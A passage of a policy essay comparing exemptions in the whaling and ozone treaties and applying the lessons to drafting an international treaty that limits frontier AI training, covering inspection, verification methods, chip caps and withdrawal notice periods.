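Judged by its first year, this exemption looked likely to undo the ban. Developed countries asked for about 18,700 tonnes for 2005 and received 86% of it. The United States alone received 9,553 tonnes, although American companies had nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, wrote that rich countries had managed to get extensions on the ground that no economically viable substitute existed.

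The exempted amounts of methyl bromide then fell almost every year. The United States received no exemption after 2016. By 2025 only Canada had one, for 2.85 tonnes to treat soil at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where worries about groundwater ruled out the other fumigants. Canada planned to stop requesting exemptions by 2026, and its regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as the Farms.com article *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports.

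This success came only after the parties had allowed developed countries about 60,000 tonnes in total after the ban was supposed to take effect. The record may also look better than it is, because only countries that apply for exemptions must report their stocks. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel suspects that others hold around 1,000 tonnes, which farmers could be using without any exemption.

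### Why one exemption grew and the other shrank

The most important difference is probably who decided on exemptions. Japan granted its own whaling permits, and the Commission's scientific committee could only comment on them. By contrast, no country could approve its own critical use of methyl bromide. The other parties had reasons to be strict, since their farmers had already paid to switch and were competing with growers who had not. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties recorded in their 2024 decision that all of them should strive to respect their technical committee's findings.

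Each methyl bromide exemption covered a fixed amount and expired, so an applicant had to make its case again and defend any failure to reduce its use. Japan, however, set its own catch targets for research whaling, and its second programme had no end date. The International Court of Justice thought a programme with a time frame and intermediate targets would have been more appropriate.

Substitutes also explain a good deal, perhaps more than admirers of the procedure admit. Growers could turn to other fumigants, steam, grafted plants or soilless cultivation, and these improved as more growers used them. Researchers could replace some lethal sampling with skin samples and satellite tags, but these methods do not produce meat. If the permits were partly meant to keep a fleet at sea, better research methods could not make them unnecessary.

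Publicity seems to matter least. Japan reported its whaling permits, the International Whaling Commission published the catches every year, and activists filmed the ships. Catches still grew until 2005, although the published numbers did help Australia win in court. Methyl bromide users also had to account for what they used, and the Ozone Secretariat confirms that Canada did so for 2025. Unlike with whaling, the other parties could respond by approving less the next year.

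Methyl bromide provides a test of these explanations, because the protocol also exempts its use for quarantine and before shipment, to kill pests in traded goods. Countries leave these amounts out when they calculate their controlled consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* includes this exclusion in the treaty's rules for developing countries. Each country decides how much it needs, with no cap or expiry date. Quarantine use has stayed at about 10,000 tonnes a year, while critical uses have almost disappeared. The chemical and the treaty are the same, so procedure must explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because importing countries often demand fumigation and substitutes are harder to find for cargo. The expert panel also reports confusion in some countries over whether a given stock is for quarantine or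 for controlled uses, and this confusion makes relabelling easier.

### The case for flexibility

Many political scientists would object to treating exemptions mainly as a danger. They argue that a treaty with no flexibility will collapse, and that allowing temporary departures can prevent this. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made the best-known version of this argument in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001).

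In one model of trade agreements, two governments repeatedly set trade barriers. Each gains from open trade in the long run but faces pressure at home from industries that want protection, and neither knows how strong this pressure will be next year. If the agreement has no escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks it, the other retaliates, and cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers for a time, accept a penalty agreed in advance, and then return to its obligations.

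The effect of an escape clause depends on how much a government loses by using it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would gain 1 unit by breaking its promise in an ordinary year and 10 in a bad one, and would lose 8 if the agreement collapsed. Without an escape clause, it complies in ordinary years and destroys the agreement in the first bad one, since 10 is more than 8. If using the clause means losing 3, the government still complies in ordinary years but uses the clause in bad ones, gaining 7 while the agreement survives. Any loss between 1 and 8 leads to the same behavior. If the loss were 0.5, the government would use the clause every year, and the agreement would mean little. If it were 9, the government would break the agreement instead of using the clause.

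Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause with the right penalty for using it makes agreements more durable and also easier to reach, because governments know they will not be trapped. An international body only has to confirm that a government using the clause has accepted the penalty, so that the others know it intends to return to the agreement. The body does not need the power to enforce the penalty.

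Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested part of this theory in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). They studied antidumping, which lets a country put extra duties on imports when foreign firms sell them at unfairly low prices and injure its own producers. A country can use this right only if it has a domestic law and an agency for doing so. They asked whether the countries that could use it made stronger trade commitments.

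Simply comparing countries with and without an antidumping law would mislead, because a government that already plans to open its markets may pass such a law for that very reason. The study therefore estimated the adoption of the law and the trade commitments together, to isolate the law's effect on the commitments. After this correction, countries with an antidumping law were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter ceilings on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

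This is good evidence that flexibility helps states make commitments, although such statistical corrections depend on assumptions that readers cannot fully check. It is weaker evidence about whether exemptions erode commitments, because the study does not follow one commitment through decades of growing use of its exemptions. But the later history of antidumping is fairly reassuring. By the WTO's count, new investigations rose from 157 in 1995 to more than 350 in 2001, as developing countries took up a practice that a few rich countries had dominated. The number then roughly halved over the next decade, and world trade kept growing.

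The theory also fits the whaling and methyl bromide cases better than it first appears. Rosendorff and Milner recommend escape clauses that are burdensome to use and temporary. Japan lost some money and a lot of goodwill over its whaling permits, but the convention required nothing in return for them, and Japan could renew them every year. Applicants for a methyl bromide exemption faced no fine, but they had to spend up to three years proving their need, and the exemption soon expired.

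The research exemption may have kept Japan in the whaling convention for three decades, which would be an argument for flexibility. Japan announced its departure less than five years after the court narrowed the exemption. But by then it had restarted its Antarctic hunt under the same exemption, and it gave the moratorium on commercial whaling as its reason for leaving.

For frontier AI, the model's main weakness is its assumption that departures are temporary. Trade can recover after a government lifts an emergency tariff, but a government that ends an emergency training run keeps the AI system it trained. Parties might also be unable to set a workable penalty for using the clause. If a decisive lead were worth 50 instead of 10, a government would accept any penalty below 8 to use the clause, and would break the treaty if the penalty were higher. With a penalty below 8, the treaty would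 remain formally in force but permit the act that mattered most. The argument is much stronger for duties whose suspension does no lasting damage, such as a six-month pause in reporting after a leak.

### Conditions that favour erosion

Frontier AI meets, or could plausibly meet, most of the conditions under which exemptions have eroded treaties. Two of these conditions depend on what negotiators write: whether the party using an exemption can judge its own case, and whether the exemption lacks a cap or end date. The others come mainly from the technology and the rivalry around it.

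| Condition | Evidence | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides whether it qualifies | Japan's permits grew; critical uses of methyl bromide, which the parties judged together, shrank | Probably, for defence. The United States already claims this right in trade, and China would hardly accept less |
| The exemption has no cap or end date | Research whaling and quarantine fumigation both lasted | Open. Negotiators can set both, but a cap on military training would be hard to verify |
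| Exempt and forbidden activities yield the same product | Research whaling supplied meat | Yes for general models, whose weights serve any user. Mostly no for specialised systems |
| One party's use gives its rivals a reason to follow | The cascade model; only weak evidence from whaling | Yes, strongly, between the United States and China. Hardly at all among states without frontier developers |
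| Other parties cannot see how much use there is | Unreported stocks of methyl bromide | Yes for secret military sites. Less so for large commercial data centres |
| Users have no acceptable substitute | Quarantine use persisted where alternatives were scarce | Partly. Existing models can do much military work, but not for an army that wants a stronger model than its rival's |
| An industry depends on the exemption | Textile quotas outlived a one-year arrangement by more than four decades | Not yet, because there is no treaty. The companies that would benefit already exist and are very rich |
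| Technology changes faster than the parties revise the text | An allowance for further training could match a banned run within about two years | Yes, and more quickly than in any of the older cases |
| Review comes after the user has gained what it wanted | The whaling judgment came 27 years after the first permits | Yes. A training run takes months, and its owner keeps the model whatever a tribunal later decides |

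## Drafting clauses that keep exemptions narrow

The wording of an exemption determines who judges it and when it ends. The three invented clauses below illustrate this. Each starts from the same duty to prohibit training runs above the treaty's limit and let international inspectors check compliance.

### One duty in three versions

The loosest version needs only five extra words, "subject to its domestic law".

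> Each party shall, subject to its domestic law, prohibit training runs above the limit and admit inspectors to every large data centre on its territory.

A stricter version deletes those words and adds a separate paragraph.

> A party may restrict an inspection only as far as a constitutional right listed for that party in Annex A requires. It shall notify the other parties in advance and give its reasons.

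Each party would list its rights when it joined. The United States, for example, might list the protection against unreasonable searches. A party could add to its list later only with the other parties' consent, so a government couldn't escape inspections by amending its constitution. The paragraph also applies only to inspections, so no party could use it to exceed the training limit.

The strictest version keeps all this and adds four conditions.

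> A party that restricts an inspection shall give inspectors equivalent evidence by other means. The restriction ends after twelve months unless a panel of experts from other parties renews it. The panel shall end it sooner if it finds the restriction unjustified. No party may restrict access to more chips than Annex B allows.

### A convenient statute and a move to an army base

Suppose a government wants to let a favoured company exceed the limit. Its parliament passes a data centre secrecy act, which makes it a crime to show foreigners a commercial computing site and permits large training runs in the national interest. Under the loosest version, the act cancels both halves of the duty, and the government does not have to tell the other parties.

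Under the stricter version, a statute is not a listed right, so turning inspectors away is a breach from the first day. The government will probably argue that the statute protects private property, if that right is on its list. It has to make this claim in writing, which gives the other parties something to dispute. But no one has the authority to settle the dispute, and the training run may finish while they are still arguing.

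The panel in the strictest version could reject the claim, but the government would still gain the weeks the panel took to decide, unless the treaty required the chips to be off in the meantime. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has a similar rule. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what chips are doing, their owner must power them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

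Suppose the company signs a contract with the army and moves its run to a data centre inside a military base. Most countries already keep foreigners out of bases by law, so under the loosest version parliament would not have to do anything. The stricter version formally requires access to the base, since military secrecy is not a constitutional right. In practice the army would probably refuse, and a government that expected this might never sign. The strictest version lets the army comply without revealing its secrets by offering other evidence, and the cap limits what the company can do on the base.

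| Version | Convenient statute | Run moved to a base |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to domestic law | Succeeds without notice | Succeeds, usually under an existing law |
| Listed rights, notice and reasons | A breach, but nobody can rule on the government's excuse | A breach if the army refuses |
| The same, with substitute evidence, expiry, review and a cap | Gains a few weeks, or nothing if the chips must be off | Possible only with the capped number of chips |

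The number in Annex B would be very hard to agree on. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, about 80 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in a year. The cap would therefore have to be about 80 chips to prevent a banned run within the twelve months, and no major army would accept that. With 1,000 chips, the run would take 29 days. A percentage would be worse than a fixed number, since 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough to finish the run in under three days. The panel would also have to add up the computing across renewals, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue the next year.

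A larger cap could work if a physical limit kept the chips from training together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, with 128 in each group, for example. Each group could run a finished model, but the groups could not efficiently share a training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. An army could then use thousands of chips in secret. But a single group of 128 could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be smaller or the exemption shorter.

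### Limits that older treaties have used

A ban on reservations is simple to write and prevents a party from adding an exemption for itself when it joins. The law of the sea convention and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, both have one. But a ban wouldn't prevent either evasion described above, because neither involves a reservation. It also encourages governments to demand exemptions in the treaty text, where every party can use them, and governments that don't get one may decide not to join.

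A closed list names the only purposes for which a party may depart from its duty. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lists ten, including health and public morals, and forbids using any of them as a disguised restriction on trade. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the European Union's ban on seal products protected public morals. But it ruled against the way the EU had exempted indigenous hunters, because in practice the exemption favoured hunters in Greenland over those in Canada. This suggests that a closed list also needs a test of how parties use it, especially if it includes a term as broad as public morals. The disadvantage of a closed list is that drafters may leave out a genuine need.

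An exemption that expires can persuade a hesitant government to join without giving it a permanent privilege. Article 124 of the Rome Statute let a new party refuse the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Only France and Colombia used it, and France gave it up about a year early. Seven years would be far too long for frontier AI. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If periods are short, however, a party with a lasting need must keep reapplying and cannot plan on being approved.

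The most encouraging precedent for a quota is in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. It must make most of them in a single small facility, with limits on equipment size and access for inspectors. The major military powers accepted this quota, which is partly a defence exemption. It works because a tonne is plenty for testing gas masks but very little for fighting a war. With frontier AI, there is no similar gap between what armies want and what a treaty would have to prevent.

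A compensation clause requires a party that uses an exemption to give something up in return. Under WTO rules, a country that raises an emergency tariff is supposed to offer its trading partners other concessions. If they cannot agree, the partners may eventually withdraw equivalent concessions. The United States imposed emergency steel tariffs of up to 30% in 2002 and dropped them in December 2003, after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports. In an AI treaty, a party that closed 1,000 chips to inspectors could switch off 1,000 others, which inspectors can confirm fairly easily. This would discourage parties from using the exemption, but it wouldn't reduce the harm when they did, because idle chips in one building don't make a secret training run in another any safer.

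Reciprocal suspension, in which the other parties stop performing the same duty, is riskier. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, although the treaty did not provide for suspension. The United States withheld its own missile data in response. Both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads, but each then had less information about whether the other was doing so. If one party to an AI treaty closed a site to inspectors, the others would be wiser to withhold chips than to close their own sites.

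Other parties can also decide by vote whether to grant an exemption. WTO members may waive a duty by a three-quarters majority, though they normally seek consensus. The waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, its conditions and an end date, and members must review it annually if it lasts more than a year. They used this procedure in 2003 to permit restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds. Voting takes time and invites bargaining over unrelated matters. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each insist on a veto.

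A veto does much less harm if deadlock leaves the duty in place. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can approve carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above the ban's threshold. Either of the two council members can block a carve-out, in which case the limit stands. But for challenge inspections, the same veto protects the suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could use that rule for inspections and keep the veto for carve-outs.

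### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check a sensitive site without seeing everything in it. Under the chemical weapons rules, for example, inspected states can cover equipment and negotiate which rooms to open. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid the warheads' design. Scher and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a former missile factory could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the factory.

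The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random. If a data centre has 100 equal rooms and inspectors enter 20, they have a 20% chance of entering any particular room, so a secret kept in one room is fairly safe. But if a training run occupies ten rooms, they have about a 90% chance of entering at least one of them. Random choice therefore suits inspections for frontier training, which takes up a lot of space, provided that inspectors can recognise training when they see it.

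Scher and colleagues would treat sensitive sites differently from commercial ones, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit this could make the agreement look unfair. For a challenge inspection, they would require access within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That is soon enough to catch the 69-hour run on 10,000 H100 chips described earlier, but 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about seven hours, before inspectors arrived. Their draft would also close the convention's gap on departing staff by letting officials search people who leave the site before inspectors get access.

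Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for that reason, and it recommends inspecting only the largest groups of AI chips. This would cost less and draw fewer objections, but a government that wanted to cheat would know how small to keep its secret site.

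### What inspectors could confirm about an exempt site

Inspectors can already count chips and watch a known building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it takes many people and is not continuous. Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are also the least mature. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computing inside data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort.

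Measurements from outside the chip may help inspectors detect undeclared computing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on one chip that detected nearly all undeclared training after the permitted work had been honestly recorded. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, though the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the declared work. An exempt site may allow neither recording nor rerunning. If an army never lets inspectors record its permitted work, they have nothing to compare later readings with, and it is unlikely to give them secret programs to rerun.

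*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a site, which could also let inspectors check the operator's claims about it. This method does not cover undeclared chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to be available sooner than most technical methods. But whistleblowers are a poor safeguard on a base, where staff have passed loyalty checks and may go to prison for talking.

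Undeclared sites are even harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites would fail while monitored sites could still be checked. It reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site just below that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. An exemption that requires a party to declare the site is therefore much safer than one that doesn't, even if inspectors learn little beyond the number of chips.

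Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres on military installations at all, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping them away from sensitive sites where possible. If the treaty included such a rule, moving a data centre to an army base would be a breach as soon as construction started, and satellite images might show the construction. Armies would lose some convenience and perhaps some security, because they would have to guard a separate site and connect it to their networks.

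### When a party would rather leave

Each of these conditions makes membership less attractive, and a party that cannot get an exemption may leave. Suppose a party would lose 5 units of value if it stayed without an exemption, but only 3, in chip supplies and goodwill, if it left. It would then leave. To keep it, the others must raise the loss from leaving above 5 or offer a partial exemption that reduces the loss from staying below 3. Negotiators should therefore settle the exemptions and the terms of withdrawal together.

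Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of older treaties on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out a condition that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. The arms control treaties usually allow this, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, if the state itself judges that extraordinary events justify it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on this ground in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter, because a party at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war is over. The same rule in an AI treaty would apply when the temptation to race was greatest, but no state with nuclear weapons has accepted it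 for nuclear weapons.

If a treaty had no withdrawal clause, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would let a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change and it radically transformed their remaining duties. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI. But if the negotiators had discussed that possibility, they would have foreseen it, so the argument might well fail.

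Finke also asks when the members should relax the limit together, and proposes four criteria for choosing the condition that would trigger this. The condition should be accurate, so that it tracks whether the danger has fallen even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. It should also preserve states' sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has fallen. Progress in preparing for advanced AI, such as building systems that withstand determined attempts at misuse, would be more accurate but harder to agree on. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.

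Because nobody can yet write an accurate condition, Finke recommends an initial five-year period in which a new organisation would work one out. The proposal would then need the parties' approval. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This sensibly postpones a question nobody can answer now, but the default seems wrong. If the agreement ends unless the parties act, a government that wants to race only has to refuse every proposal and wait. Finke acknowledges that developers could spend the last months preparing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a first period, of 25 years, but its parties then had to either extend it for further periods or make it permanent. They made it permanent in 1995. An AI treaty could keep its limit in force until the parties agreed on a replacement, while still letting each exemption expire every year. Some governments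 would refuse to join on those terms because they could be stuck with a limit that no longer served its purpose, so the right to withdraw would matter more.

### Four months' notice and the time it takes to build

Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice. The proposal addresses a case in which a country outside the agreement has been far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the limit before that country catches up. Finke cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. Four months is fairly short compared with older treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke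 cites.

The notice period can start only once a member has discovered the construction, decided to leave and given notice. The table compares the date the member would be free to train with the date the rival's data centre would be ready, assuming that discovery and the decision together take three months for a slow project and one month for a fast one.

| Rival's building time | Delay before notice | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
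|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 5 months before | 3 months after |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month after | 9 months after |

Four months is therefore well within the time it takes to build a gigawatt project, but slightly longer than the fastest builder needs. Being a month late would probably not matter much, because the member already has data centres and better methods, and the rival still has to train its model.

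The calculation also depends on a high limit. Finke assumes that a run at the limit would need roughly as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a frontier model today. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a rival could put 10,000 chips in an existing building and finish in three days, so no notice period for withdrawal would be short enough. Members would have to rely on keeping chips away from outsiders. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

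A short notice period gives the remaining members less protection against a member that leaves. The departing member already has data centres, and four months' notice is long enough to build another at the fastest speed on record. With 100,000 H100 chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after its notice expired. The others would have about five months' warning, or less if it started building before it gave notice.

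Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for this reason. Within that time, the departing state would have to remove its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment from its territory, or destroy them, under the other parties' supervision. Their council could also limit yearly world production of AI chips, so that no party could stockpile enough to race as soon as it left. They say they did not readily find exit terms this strong in older treaties. A state that was leaving to train a larger model would be unlikely to surrender its chips, but the other parties would see the breach months before it could lawfully start training. The draft would then permit sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Few governments would join a treaty on those terms unless they were already very frightened of AI.

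Drafters could use both periods, with four months for a member that shows the panel evidence of an outsider's project and 12 months for any other reason. They could also make leaving unnecessary by letting the members raise the limit together for a short time if an outsider were catching up. The 30-day power in the draft by Scher and colleagues seems broad enough for that. Everyone would then train somewhat larger models, which is dangerous, but the inspectors would still be in the data centres.

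However long the notice period is, the treaty should specify what happens if a state suspends its notice of withdrawal. In March 1993, North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice with one day left. In January 2003, it announced that it was resuming its withdrawal, which would take effect the next day.
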